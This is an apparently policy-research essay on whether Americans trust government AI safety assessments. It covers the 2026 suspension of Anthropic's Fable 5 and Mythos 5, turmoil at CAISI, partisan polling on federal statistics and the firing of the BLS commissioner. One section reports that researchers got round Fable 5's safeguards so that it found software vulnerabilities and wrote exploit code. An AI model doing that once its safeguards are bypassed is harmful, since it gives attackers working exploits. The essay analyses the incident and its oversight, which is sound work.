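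The government cited its national security powers but published little of its evidence. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. The administration does not seem to have published any technical findings of its own.

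The President's allies presented the order as a temporary safety measure. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix "the safety issue", after which the administration would lift the control and Fable could return to general release. He added, "The Admin wants all of this to happen as soon as possible" (InfoQ, 2026).

Officials had good reasons to act quickly. The warning came from Amazon, which had invested in Anthropic and had little to gain from embarrassing it, although Amazon also develops its own AI models. Anthropic had itself publicized the danger of the underlying model. Officials could not have published Amazon's report that Friday without showing attackers the flaw, and they could reverse the order within days if the alarm proved false.

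But the administration was also in a dispute with Anthropic, which it had designated a supply-chain risk earlier in 2026 after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". This history makes the order weaker evidence that Fable 5 was unusually dangerous. Suppose an outsider initially puts the chance that it was at 30%. If officials would restrict a favoured company 50% of the time when its model was dangerous and 5% of the time when it was not, an order against that company would raise the estimate to about 81% (0.15 / (0.15 + 0.035)). If they would restrict a company they disliked 90% of the time when its model was dangerous and 50% of the time when it was not, the order would raise the estimate only to about 44% (0.27 / (0.27 + 0.35)).

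Anthropic complied but disagreed. In its account, the jailbreak had exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Before the launch, the company, the American government, UK AISI and private testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic argued that perfect resistance is probably impossible and that the government's standard, applied to everyone, would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that government should be able to block unsafe models through a legal process "grounded in technical facts".

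Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, had an obvious commercial interest in this version, but independent security experts gave that version some support. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter, "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections", calling on the administration to reverse the order. Nearly 150 security leaders signed, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They worried about the precedent, because defenders look for flaws in their own software with the same skills that attackers use, and a rule against any model that could help with this would take the tools from both.

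The signers also disputed the facts, writing that users could get the same capability from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, older Anthropic models and Chinese models such as Kimi 2.7. Stamos distinguished between the two withdrawn models, saying in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that only Mythos 5 and an earlier Mythos version could turn a demonstration of a flaw into a complete attack on their own. The signers' defence of Fable 5 is therefore weaker when applied to Mythos 5, although the reported jailbreak concerned Fable 5. The signers had an interest in the outcome because they wanted to keep using these tools, and they could not assess any classified evidence the government may have held.

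### How the order ended

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations, and on 30 June, after 18 days, it lifted the controls on both models. Users regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier makes the model refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, faster warning of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government testing and research.

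The same document contains the fullest public account of the evidence. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic repeated the work on weaker models and reported that many of them found the same vulnerabilities and that all eight models it tried, including its small model Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration. It also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

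Outsiders could test some of these claims better than others.

| Claim | Who made it | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's researchers got round the safeguards | Amazon, the government and Anthropic | Little, but the parties to the dispute agree on it |
| The danger justified an immediate order | The Commerce Department | Almost nothing, because officials gave their evidence in private |
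| Weaker models could do the same | Anthropic and the signers of the open letter | The other models are available, but an exact repeat needs Amazon's report |
| The new safeguard blocks the technique more than 99% of the time | Anthropic | Researchers can attack the restored model, but the figure comes from the company |
| CAISI judged the old and new safeguards very strong | Anthropic | Nothing from CAISI itself, which does not seem to have published its tests |

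The public learned of CAISI's judgement only from the company it had tested. If the account is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards that the government had found inadequate on 12 June. There may be an innocent explanation, since strong safeguards can still have a flaw that needs fixing. A short statement from CAISI could have settled the point, and the flaw was no longer a reason for silence because Anthropic had by then blocked the technique.

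Without such a statement, each side could keep its own version, and the public record fits both. A supporter of the President could point out that a firm order had produced a repair and closer cooperation in under three weeks, without a new law. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*, in the conservative Washington Examiner, attributes the change to the added safeguards. An opponent could reply that officials had used a minor flaw to extract concessions from a company they disliked. Bove (2026) called the result "a fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

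Part of the trouble was that the two sides had no agreed measure of how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since started to draft one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much more it lets a user do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs, and how easily others could find it. A government could publish scores like these without revealing how the jailbreak works. But Anthropic proposed the criteria after its own dispute, and the first criterion favours Anthropic's side, so a sceptic would want somebody else to do the scoring.

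### Two directors in four months

Chris Fall resigned as CAISI's director on 20 July, after three months in the post. In May he had called "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential to understanding the most advanced AI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). The Commerce Department confirmed his departure without giving a reason, according to Quartz (2026), and made NIST's director, Arvind Raman, acting head.

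Fall had got the job because his predecessor, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lasted only four days in April. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), in the conservative Daily Signal, reports that Commerce picked Fall while Burns was still joining the department and that an official thanked Burns for being willing to serve. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* blames the White House for Burns's removal and links it to the White House's dislike of Anthropic.

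A defender of the decision could argue that a former Anthropic employee should not judge Anthropic's models, much as critics of METR object to its staff's ties to AI companies. But Burns's career history was public when Commerce chose him, and the department did not publicly cite a conflict of interest as its reason. Outsiders could confirm that both people had left, but not why.

### What Congress asked in August

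Despite the reported pause, CAISI published assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, in July. The Kimi K3 assessment shows how much a government can publish about a dangerous capability. It includes the number of attempts, the margins of error and a warning that the estimate of the model's overall cyber ability rests on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. That benchmark, Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, is public, so another laboratory could repeat the test. Kimi K3 achieved the most serious kind of break-in on none of the 41 tasks, compared with an average of 20 for the strongest models.

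So the instruction may have exempted Chinese models, or officials may have applied it loosely. An exemption would let the government warn its citizens without helping its rivals, but it would also suit a government that wants American products to look safe.

On 13 August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick and requested answers by 1 September. Khanna (2026) asked for the specific justification for the loss of the two directors, the block on CAISI's reports and the removal of a web page about its testing agreements with companies. He also complained that CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration's own AI Action Plan had told it to study them and publish as appropriate.

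Khanna's letter shows how little outsiders knew. Even with a professional staff, a member of Congress could not establish exactly what had stopped at CAISI. He wrote that the White House had ousted Fall, whereas Commerce had called it a resignation. He also cited reports that CAISI was unable to publish its assessments, yet in the same letter he relied on its assessment of Kimi K3, published three weeks earlier.

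It was also hard to tell which official should answer. Budd had written to two officials and sent copies to five more. In August, a group of senators sent the U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), about access to the most advanced models, to six officials at the State, Treasury and Commerce Departments and the White House. Keeping decisions inside the executive is supposed to make it clear whom to blame, but here only the President was senior to everyone involved. In September, organisations as far apart politically as the free-market R Street Institute and the left-leaning consumer group Public Citizen signed Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which urged the White House to publish its framework.

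### A new name and a line to the White House

CAISI was renamed CAISSI in the autumn. President Trump had ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" and announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). The announcement followed a meeting with the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). The new name did not change the centre's formal position. On a careers page updated on 30 September, CAISSI still described itself as a research unit "reporting directly to the NIST Director".

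In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Critics feared that officials could alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. The White House did not respond to specific questions about CAISSI, but said that Trump had commissioned his council of science advisers to write a report on risks.

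An informal arrangement is harder to challenge than a formal one. A rule must be written down and usually announced, so journalists can read it and courts can examine it. A request to keep a White House office informed may leave no public record, and the public may not learn if it ends. Some contact with the White House is normal for any agency, and the two accounts do not show that anyone changed a finding. But they give doubters a specific reason to suspect it, and CAISSI has no recent research to point to in response because it has stopped publishing.

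By November there was little sign that closeness to the President had brought CAISSI more money. Its budget was about an eighth of the British institute's, and it had no permanent director. Its careers page in September showed none of its six teams hiring. The new arrangement was only weeks old, so more money may still come. But a larger budget at the President's discretion would also give the staff more to lose by displeasing him.

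Assessors can work closely with ministers and still publish their findings. UK AISI is also part of a government department, yet it published its December 2026 results on OpenAI's two strongest models.

### The Pentagon's weapons test reports

Weapons testing raises the same conflict, since an enemy could learn from the results where a missile fails. The Pentagon's independent testing office still published annual reports on whether major weapons worked. In August 2026, the office removed all its public reports from its website (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that transparency about the safety and effectiveness of weapons was one of the office's most important functions. The Pentagon defended its wider cuts to the office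 as a way to save money.

Taking down old reports does little for security, because foreign intelligence services will have copied them long ago. It mainly affects citizens and journalists who did not keep copies. The security argument is stronger for withholding future reports. Saving money is a weak reason to remove old ones, because leaving files on a website costs almost nothing.

The public can still judge this case better than the AI cases. Anyone with saved copies of the office's reports can compare what it used to disclose with what it discloses now, and can see whether past reports embarrassed the makers of particular weapons. CAISI's reports on American models stopped before it had built up a comparable record, so outsiders have little basis for judging what is now missing.

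## Does trust follow an agency's conduct or the party in power?

Americans' trust in a federal finding may depend on how the agency behaves, or mainly on whether their own party holds the White House. If conduct matters most, an agency that publishes on schedule, discloses its methods and keeps politicians out of its work should keep the trust of both parties when the presidency changes hands. If the party in power matters most, those practices will do little to stop Republicans from doubting the agency under a Democratic president, or Democrats under a Republican one.

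Polls cannot easily separate the effect of an agency's conduct from that of the party in power, because new presidents also change how agencies behave. They appoint new heads, move budgets and rewrite policies, so a Democrat who loses trust in an agency under a Republican president may be reacting to the party or to what the agency now does. The most useful polls repeat a question in the same words under different presidents, or before and after an agency's conduct changes under one president.

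### Federal agencies under Trump, Biden and Trump again

AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) surveyed 1,036 adults between 29 July and 10 August 2026. AP-NORC is a polling centre that the Associated Press runs with NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. USAFacts, a nonprofit that republishes government data, paid for the poll, and its staff worked on every part of it. The nonprofit also has a cause to promote, since its *America's public data has a trust problem. Now what?* (2026) calls the results "a call to action" for reliable federal data.

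The poll asked how much people trusted information about the government from various sources, including federal agencies. AP-NORC had asked the same question in September 2020, near the end of Trump's first term, and in the summer of 2024, under Biden. The table gives the share who trusted federal agencies at least "a moderate amount".

| | 2020 (Trump) | 2024 (Biden) | 2026 (Trump) |
|---|---|---|---|
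| Republicans | 48% | 26% | 49% |
| Independents | 35% | 37% | 41% |
| Democrats | 56% | 72% | 41% |
| All adults | 50% | 48% | 44% |

Between 2024 and 2026, trust rose by 23 points among Republicans and fell by 31 among Democrats. These changes are far too large to be chance, since the margin of error in 2026 was 6.4 points for Republicans, 6.0 for Democrats and 4.1 for all adults. If people had been judging only the accuracy of the agencies' work, trust should have moved in the same direction in both parties.

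Since the 1960s, trust in government has been consistently higher among members of the president's party, according to *Trust in government remains low, with significant partisan shifts*, from the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that works to improve the civil service. In a September 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 26% of Republicans and 9% of Democrats trusted the federal government always or most of the time.

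The Republican recovery was shallow, though. Only 9% of Republicans trusted agencies "a great deal" or "quite a bit" in 2026, against 8% in 2024, so almost the whole gain came from people who now trusted them a moderate amount. (One of AP-NORC's summary slides mislabels the 26% and 49% as high trust, but AP-NORC's press release describes them correctly.)

The party in power does not fully explain the Democrats' answers either. Trump was president in both 2020 and 2026, yet Democrats' trust was 15 points lower in 2026. That gap makes up about half of their 31-point fall since 2024. The drop below the 2020 level may be a response to conduct, since Trump's second administration closed whole agencies and thousands of federal employees left. But Democrats may also have come to dislike Trump more or heard more warnings from their own leaders.

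If the two parties had only swapped levels of trust, the national average would have stayed about the same. AP-NORC also asks how likely people are to consider information factual if federal agencies have verified it. Between 26% and 29% answered "extremely" or "very" likely in 2019, 2020 and 2024, under two presidents of different parties, but only 19% did in 2026. The share of people with high trust in federal information about jobs and unemployment fell from 25% to 15% between 2024 and 2026. Losses among Democrats probably account for much of these declines, but Republicans did not make up for those losses.

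### Trusting information that the president influences

Many Republicans do not seem to think that agencies have become more independent under Trump. In 2026, 55% of Republicans told AP-NORC that the president's political beliefs had a great deal or quite a bit of influence on federal information, up from 45% under Biden. Among Democrats, 63% said so. Only 26% of all adults thought that agency employees' beliefs had that much influence.

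Republicans became more likely both to think the president influences federal information and to trust that information. This fits Lupia and McCubbins's account, in which listeners believe a speaker who shares their interests. It is discouraging for supporters of shielding, because it suggests that people mind political influence mostly when it comes from the other side. Supporters can take some encouragement from the 55% of the president's own party who recognise the problem that shielding addresses.

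Trust does not always return when a person's party takes power. *Six in 10 Americans don’t trust what the federal government tells them* (Thomson-Deveaux and Sanders, 2026), which covers the same poll, reports that only 29% of Republicans had high trust in government certifications of election results, barely more than in 2024. Democrats' trust in certifications fell from 65% to 44%. Trump had won the presidency in between, but he had kept repeating false claims of mass fraud in the 2020 election. On this subject, Republicans' trust seems to have depended more on what Trump said than on who was in office.

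Vaccine advice was the only subject without a large party gap. About six in ten Democrats, Republicans and independents alike had little or no trust in what the federal government told them about vaccines. Their reasons may have been opposite, as many Republicans had probably doubted vaccine advice since the pandemic and many Democrats may have begun to doubt it when the administration changed the recommendations. Equal distrust from both parties would not make an AI assessor more credible.

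### Confidence in the government to regulate AI

Democrats have also overtaken Republicans in doubting the government's handling of AI. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) compares answers from 2024 with answers from 17 to 23 February 2026. Pew asked how much confidence people had in the US government "to regulate use of AI effectively". The share with little or no confidence fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats. Among all adults it rose from 62% to 67%. Pew counts independents who lean towards a party as its supporters. Pew's main funder is its parent charity, the Pew Charitable Trusts (Pew Research Center, 2022).

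Views of AI companies shifted in the same direction, but by less. In 2024, 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. By 2026, the shares were 53% of Republicans and 65% of Democrats. People may have come to associate the companies with an administration that favoured the industry. If so, trust in a company's claims about its own models can split along party lines, as trust in the government's claims can.

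In 2025 surveys, Republicans and Democrats were about equally concerned about AI, but Republicans were more likely to trust the United States to regulate it and Democrats were more likely to trust the European Union. In a Pew survey of 5,023 adults in June, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life (Anderson and Bishop, 2025, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*). In another survey of 3,605 adults that March, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 33% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so.

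These questions are about regulation, which involves choices that people can reasonably judge by their politics. A Democrat who wants strict rules has good reason to lose confidence in an administration that opposes them, even if every test result it publishes is accurate. An AI risk assessment is a finding, so opinions of official statistics are a better guide to how people would receive one, at least when it reports measured capabilities.

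### Do the parties agree about federal statistics?

Polls on trust in federal statistics give conflicting results. SSRS surveyed 1,030 adults between 19 and 22 March 2026, with a margin of error of 3 points. It found that 53% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats tended to trust federal statistics, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The figure for independents was lower, at 39%. SSRS names no outside client for the poll.

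In the same poll, 69% of Democrats had very little or no confidence in the federal government, compared with 32% of Republicans. Many Democrats must therefore have trusted the government's statistics despite having little or no confidence in the government overall. This is the best evidence in the American polls that people can judge an agency's figures separately from the president it works under.

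The parties reached this agreement while trust was falling. When SSRS (2025) asked 1,029 adults the same questions in June 2025, 57% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans tended to trust federal statistics. Nine months later both shares were lower, and trust among all adults had dropped from 53% to 47%. The share of Democrats who thought the staff of statistical agencies were honest and professional fell from 53% to 41%, while the Republican share stayed at 34%, so the gap shrank from 19 points to 7.

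The same president was in office for both polls, so a change of party cannot explain the fall in trust in federal statistics. Between the polls, Trump dismissed the BLS commissioner and the government shut down for six weeks, either of which could have damaged trust. But high confidence in state governments, which had no part in those events, also fell, from 21% to 16%. Some of the fall in trust in federal statistics, from 27% to 20% on the comparable question, therefore probably reflects a general loss of trust in government.

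A longer survey series shows a more partisan pattern. Since June 2025, NORC has asked samples of about 1,100 adults whether they tend to trust federal statistics, on behalf of the American Statistical Association, the professional body for statisticians. The Annie E. Casey Foundation, the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation and Funders for the Future of Public Data fund the project, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and the California Community Foundation funded it earlier, according to the association's *Assessing and Monitoring the Health of Federal Statistics*. The association has defended the federal statistical system since 1839, so it has a stake in the subject, but no obvious stake in how either party's supporters answer.

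*Federal Data Use and Perspectives on Federal Statistics* (American Statistical Association, 2025) reports that 69% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans tended to trust federal statistics in June 2025, a gap of 22 points in the same month that SSRS found a gap of one. By September the share was 63% among Democrats and 46% among Republicans, while among independents it had gone from 46% to 39%. Each of these party figures has a standard error of 3 to 5 points, so the real value could easily be 6 to 10 points away, and none of the changes within a party was statistically significant.

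Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the two polls in June. NORC counts people who lean towards a party as its supporters, which may contribute to the difference, and both firms survey people who have agreed to join a panel. Only about 3% of the people NORC tried to reach answered, according to the American Statistical Association's *AmeriSpeak Panel Study of Perspectives on Federal Statistics* (2026). Weighting can correct for the age or education of those who refuse, but correcting for refusals that come from distrust is harder.

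The NORC estimate of trust among all adults was between 48% and 51% from December 2025 to April 2026, and 51% in September 2026. The association now puts the June 2025 figure at 55% (57% in its 2025 report) and does not consider the fall since then statistically significant. Trust therefore fell slightly or held steady after the summer of 2025.

The series also covers the dismissal of the BLS commissioner on 1 August 2025, which fell between two rounds of interviews. In late July, 36% of adults thought federal statistics were generally accurate, and in late August 39% did. Most people either had not heard of the dismissal or did not think it affected the figures. But among people with postgraduate education, who were more likely to have followed the news, the share who tended to trust federal statistics fell from 86% in June to 74% in late August. This group also leans Democratic, so the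 fall in its trust could reflect party, conduct or both.

### The economy, and the words "federal government"

The polling firm YouGov found a far wider gap when it asked 1,073 adults, between 17 February and 1 March 2026, how much they trusted "the data reported about the economy by the federal government". Among Republicans, 67% trusted the data completely or somewhat, compared with 22% of Democrats. A year earlier, YouGov's *Trust in Government Statistics* (2025) put the same question to 1,120 people and found the parties level, at 55% and 54%. The margin of error in both polls was about 4 points for the whole sample and wider for each party. YouGov names no outside sponsor for either poll.

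| Poll | Question | Date | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | Trust federal economic data | March 2025 | 55% | 54% |
| SSRS | Tend to trust federal statistics | June 2025 | 56% | 57% |
| American Statistical Association (NORC) | Tend to trust federal statistics | June 2025 | 47% | 69% |
| American Statistical Association (NORC) | Tend to trust federal statistics | September 2025 | 46% | 63% |
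| YouGov | Trust federal economic data | Feb–March 2026 | 67% | 22% |
| SSRS | Tend to trust federal statistics | March 2026 | 53% | 50% |

The two polls from early 2026 were taken only weeks apart. YouGov's respondents volunteer for its panel, while SSRS recruits at random from a list of addresses, but the difference in wording probably matters more. SSRS gave the unemployment rate, the population count and obesity figures as examples of federal statistics. YouGov asked about the economy, which presidents often boast about, and named the federal government as the source. Some Democrats may have thought of Trump's speeches when they answered YouGov's question.

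Trust in a specific figure, the official inflation rate, also shifted. In March 2025, 33% of Republicans and 23% of Democrats rated it untrustworthy. A year later, 25% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats did. Perhaps it took time for people to stop thinking of the figure as Biden's.

Marketplace, a public radio programme on business, and Edison Research, a polling firm, asked people how much they trusted federal economic data in October 2016, under Obama, and again in October 2018, under Trump. Edison Research's *Marketplace and Edison Research Reveal a Dramatic Shift* (2018) reports that total trust rose from 55% to 60%, while partisans' views changed sharply. Marketplace's *How much do you trust government data?* (2020) found Biden's supporters less likely than Trump's to believe the data. In April 2022, under Biden, YouGov asked 1,000 people to rate 12 official statistics, from population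 counts to ocean temperatures, and Democrats were far more likely than Republicans to trust every one.

These results favour the view that trust follows the party in power, at least for economic figures and when the question mentions the government. They also make the SSRS finding less reassuring. If people trust "federal statistics" in general but doubt the government's account of the economy, a hostile politician can appeal to that doubt simply by talking about the government's account.

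### When the question names an agency

YouGov's *Trust in Government Agencies* (2026) surveyed 1,063 adults between 9 and 11 February 2026, asking them to rate 25 federal bodies by name. The gaps between Democrats and Republicans were often small. The Census Bureau was rated trustworthy by 41% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans, and the National Park Service by 60% and 61%. Even the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), six months after its commissioner was dismissed, was rated trustworthy by 27% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans. A third of adults rated BLS neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy, and another 17% did not know.

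Republicans also distrusted some agencies that their own president controlled. The share of Republicans who rated the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention untrustworthy was 3 points higher than the share who rated it trustworthy, while among Democrats the trustworthy share was 24 points higher. Democrats also rated the Environmental Protection Agency better than Republicans did. Immigration and Customs Enforcement was rated untrustworthy by 82% of Democrats and 14% of Republicans. Trust seems to depend on an agency's subject and the kind of action its findings lead to, as well as on who runs it.

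YouGov did not ask about CAISSI or its parent, NIST, and few people could have rated either. If CAISSI became better known, people might see it as they see the Census Bureau, which counts things, or the Environmental Protection Agency, whose findings lead to rules for industry. A capability evaluation looks more like a count, but people who expect it to bring regulation may treat it like a pollution report. The National Security Agency, which decides which AI models fall under classified testing, starts from a weak position, with 29% of adults rating it trustworthy and another 29% untrustworthy.

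### Who should judge AI safety

Verasight asked Americans whom they trusted more to judge the safety of AI models, the government or Anthropic, in the same poll that tested the effect of Bernie Sanders's name. It interviewed people from 18 to 29 June 2026, during the export-control dispute, and names no outside sponsor. The margin of error was 2.8 points. The government got 30% and Anthropic 14%, so more than half picked neither. Republicans preferred the government by 38% to 9%. Democrats also preferred it, even though the Trump administration was in dispute with the company.

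The same people were more willing to give the government authority than to trust its judgement. When a dispute arises, 49% thought the government should have the final say and 15% thought the companies should. Democrats (53%) and Republicans (52%) were almost equally likely to choose the government. Yet four months earlier, 74% of Democrats had told Pew that they had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. People may want government to have the final say and still expect the current one to do the job badly.

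Large majorities of both parties also supported the practices that advocates of openness and outside checking recommend. Among Democrats, 90% favored legally requiring companies to publish safety test results for the most powerful models, as did 88% of Republicans. Support for independent review was about the same. In addition, 83% of Democrats and 80% of Republicans would let the government block the release of a system it found to pose a risk.

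Answers to AP-NORC's questions about what makes information factual suggest the same thing. In 2026, 71% of respondents said it was extremely or very important that information come with an explanation of how it was gathered, while 21% said it was that important for information to include things they agreed with. Only 12% said they were very likely to consider something factual because it came from a person they agreed with politically.

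Such answers describe how people would like to think of themselves. Few will tell a pollster that they believe whatever suits their party, yet Bernie Sanders's name alone reduced Republican support for the AI stock proposal. People can sincerely support independent review and still distrust the reviewers when they report an unwelcome result, as a Republican might if they found a popular American model dangerous, or a Democrat if they found it safe. Neither Verasight nor AP-NORC tested this, because nobody in their polls had to react to such a result.

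### What data would decide it

The NORC and SSRS series both began in June 2025, five months after Trump returned to office, so neither yet covers a Democratic presidency. The earliest either could do so is January 2029. If a Democrat takes office then and trust follows the party in power, Republicans' trust in federal statistics should fall and Democrats' should rise within weeks, before the new administration has changed the agencies. If trust follows conduct, it should change little until the agencies start to behave differently.

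The samples would have to be larger. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point change within one party, a pollster needs about 1,600 of its supporters both before and after the change, or nearly 2,000 each time after allowing for weighting. A poll of 1,000 adults includes perhaps 350 supporters of a given party. Pooling four months of NORC interviews, about 4,500 people, would come close.

Surveying the same people repeatedly would also help. People who become disillusioned with Trump may stop calling themselves Republicans, which would raise average trust among the remaining Republicans even if nobody became more trusting. Panels such as NORC's and Pew's could rule this out by grouping people by the party they named in the first survey.

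Pollsters could test the effect of an agency's conduct without waiting until 2029. They could ask about trust in several named agencies every month and, when one did something notable, good or bad, compare the change in trust in that agency with the change in the others. Suppose trust in the Bureau of Labor Statistics fell by 10 points among supporters of both parties after a scandal there, while trust in the Census Bureau fell by 2. The general mood would account for about 2 points and the scandal for about 8. If only the opposition's supporters reacted, that would suggest they were judging the president. YouGov already asks about a list of agencies, but too rarely for this test. NatCen's survey on official statistics could provide a British comparison, because it has run under Conservative governments and Labour took office in July 2024, but only if the published results were broken down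 by party.

For AI, the most direct test would be an experiment using an actual finding. Researchers could show people CAISI's result for a model and randomly vary whether it was alarming or reassuring, which president was in office at the time, and whether the text mentioned a fixed release date or an outside reviewer. They would then ask people how likely the result was to be true. If mentioning a release date or a reviewer raised belief in results that a person's own party disliked, that would show that good practice can build trust across party lines. If the president's name had a larger effect than both, the case for better practice would have to rest on its other benefits, such as keeping the findings accurate.

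## Does legal independence hold when politicians attack the figures?

Americans may judge a federal finding mostly by who is president, but legal independence is still worth having if it keeps the finding accurate under political attack. The best-known recent attack on a statistical office is the firing of the BLS commissioner in August 2025. Argentina, Greece and Canada had earlier attacks, under different laws and with different results. The important questions in each country are what the law protected, what the politicians did, who noticed, what outsiders could prove about the figures, and whether trust came back.

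### The firing of Erika McEntarfer

BLS published its July jobs report at 8:30 a.m. on 1 August 2025. By about 2:30 p.m. news was spreading that President Trump had fired the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, according to the American Statistical Association's *Press Coverage of Firing of BLS Commissioner McEntarfer, August–September 2025* (2025). The Senate had confirmed McEntarfer, an economist with 20 years in government, by 86 votes to 8 in January 2024. JD Vance, then a senator and now Vice President, voted for her, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Firing BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer*.

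Trump wrote that she had "faked the Jobs Numbers" to help Democrats and pointed to the size of the bureau's routine revisions. According to *The Value of Reliable Statistics* (Bloom, Groshen and colleagues, 2026), the administration has never presented evidence of manipulation or incompetence.

The accusation also depended on a commissioner being able to change the numbers. William Beach, whom Trump appointed commissioner in his first term, explained that hundreds of analysts build the figures and about 40 people, who have served under presidents of both parties, finalise them. The commissioner first sees the result on the Wednesday before the Friday release. Michael Strain of the conservative American Enterprise Institute quoted Beach in an op-ed included in the American Statistical Association's *Statements Supporting Objective Official Statistics* (2025).

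The law gave McEntarfer little protection. An 1884 statute lets the commissioner serve for four years "unless sooner removed" and does not specify what would justify removal. The Association of Public Data Users (2025) argued that disliking the data is not a lawful reason, but the wording leaves this unsettled. In an article on the law firm Tully Rinckey's website, Peter Bonner, a former official at the government's personnel office, thought the firing might be legal but added that "it doesn't mean it's wise". American rules stopped the Labor Secretary from editing the jobs report but left the President free to fire the person in charge of it.

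The firing drew criticism from both left and right. Beach called it "totally groundless" in a post reported in The Hill's *Statisticians blast Trump over BLS firing*, and Strain wrote that there was "not a shred of evidence" for the charge. Heidi Shierholz, president of the left-leaning Economic Policy Institute, called the idea that a commissioner personally produces the numbers "preposterous". But the Republican senator Roger Marshall, who had complained about the revisions for a year, welcomed the dismissal and accused McEntarfer of "cooked-up numbers".

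Beach was close to the ideal cross-party endorser, since he was a Trump appointee contradicting Trump. The polls cannot show whether he persuaded any voters, but some Republican senators did object when Trump nominated E.J. Antoni, a conservative economist and critic of the bureau. Trump withdrew the nomination at the end of September. The American Statistical Association thinks the heavy press coverage probably helped to stop it.

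William Wiatrowski, the long-serving deputy commissioner, ran BLS for the following year. On 7 August 2026 the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, who had worked at the bureau since 2015, by 51 votes to 47. The vote also covered dozens of other nominees, so the narrow margin is weak evidence of opposition to him. At his hearing in June, senators asked Matsumoto whether he had ever believed that the bureau faked its data. He replied "no, I did not", but would not comment on the President's accusation (Miami Herald, *Trump nominee to head Bureau of Labor Statistics*, 2026). In *Opening Statement of Brett Matsumoto* (2026), he also promised that career staff would approve any change of method and that the bureau would announce it in advance.

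Nobody has found tampering since the firing. Mutikani (2026) reported for Reuters that BLS had published job losses for some months of 2025 and 2026 and a jump in inflation during the war with Iran. Hours before the Senate confirmed Matsumoto, the bureau made its largest downward revisions since the ones that got McEntarfer fired. The yearly check against state tax records also suggests there was no tampering. Eight months of the year to March 2026 came after the firing, yet the preliminary gap between the two counts for that year was only 79,000 jobs. If the bureau had been adding 50,000 jobs a month to please the President, the gap would have been about 400,000.

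The publicity around the firing probably made tampering harder, because so many people were watching. The American Statistical Association found articles about it in 86 news outlets within four days. Earlier removals drew far less attention. Larry Greenfeld, who ran the Bureau of Justice Statistics, lost his post in 2005 after he refused to alter a summary of findings on traffic stops to suit political appointees. The association found only about eight articles on his removal. It found barely half a dozen on the forced transfer in 2018 of Mary Bohman, who ran the Agriculture Department's Economic Research Service. When the administration removed Peggy Carr, who ran the National Center for Education Statistics, in February 2025, the association counted 11 articles, along with wide coverage on public radio.

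Traders and employers need BLS figures every month. No comparable group relies on an AI testing centre yet, so pressure on it could attract as little notice as the pressure on Greenfeld did.

### From newspaper articles to $25 per dollar

Bloom and colleagues tried to estimate the cost of the damage. Of the four authors, Erica Groshen ran BLS from 2013 to 2017, and Strain had condemned McEntarfer's firing when it happened. The paper also thanks McEntarfer for comments. These connections don't make the estimate wrong, but a sceptic would want to see how it was calculated.

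The Economic Policy Uncertainty Index rises when a larger share of American newspaper articles contains terms linked to uncertainty about economic policy. It averaged 251.2 in the week before the firing and 378.0 in the week from 1 August, a rise of 126.8 points, or 50%. Only four of the other 481 jobs reports since 1985 came with a larger rise.

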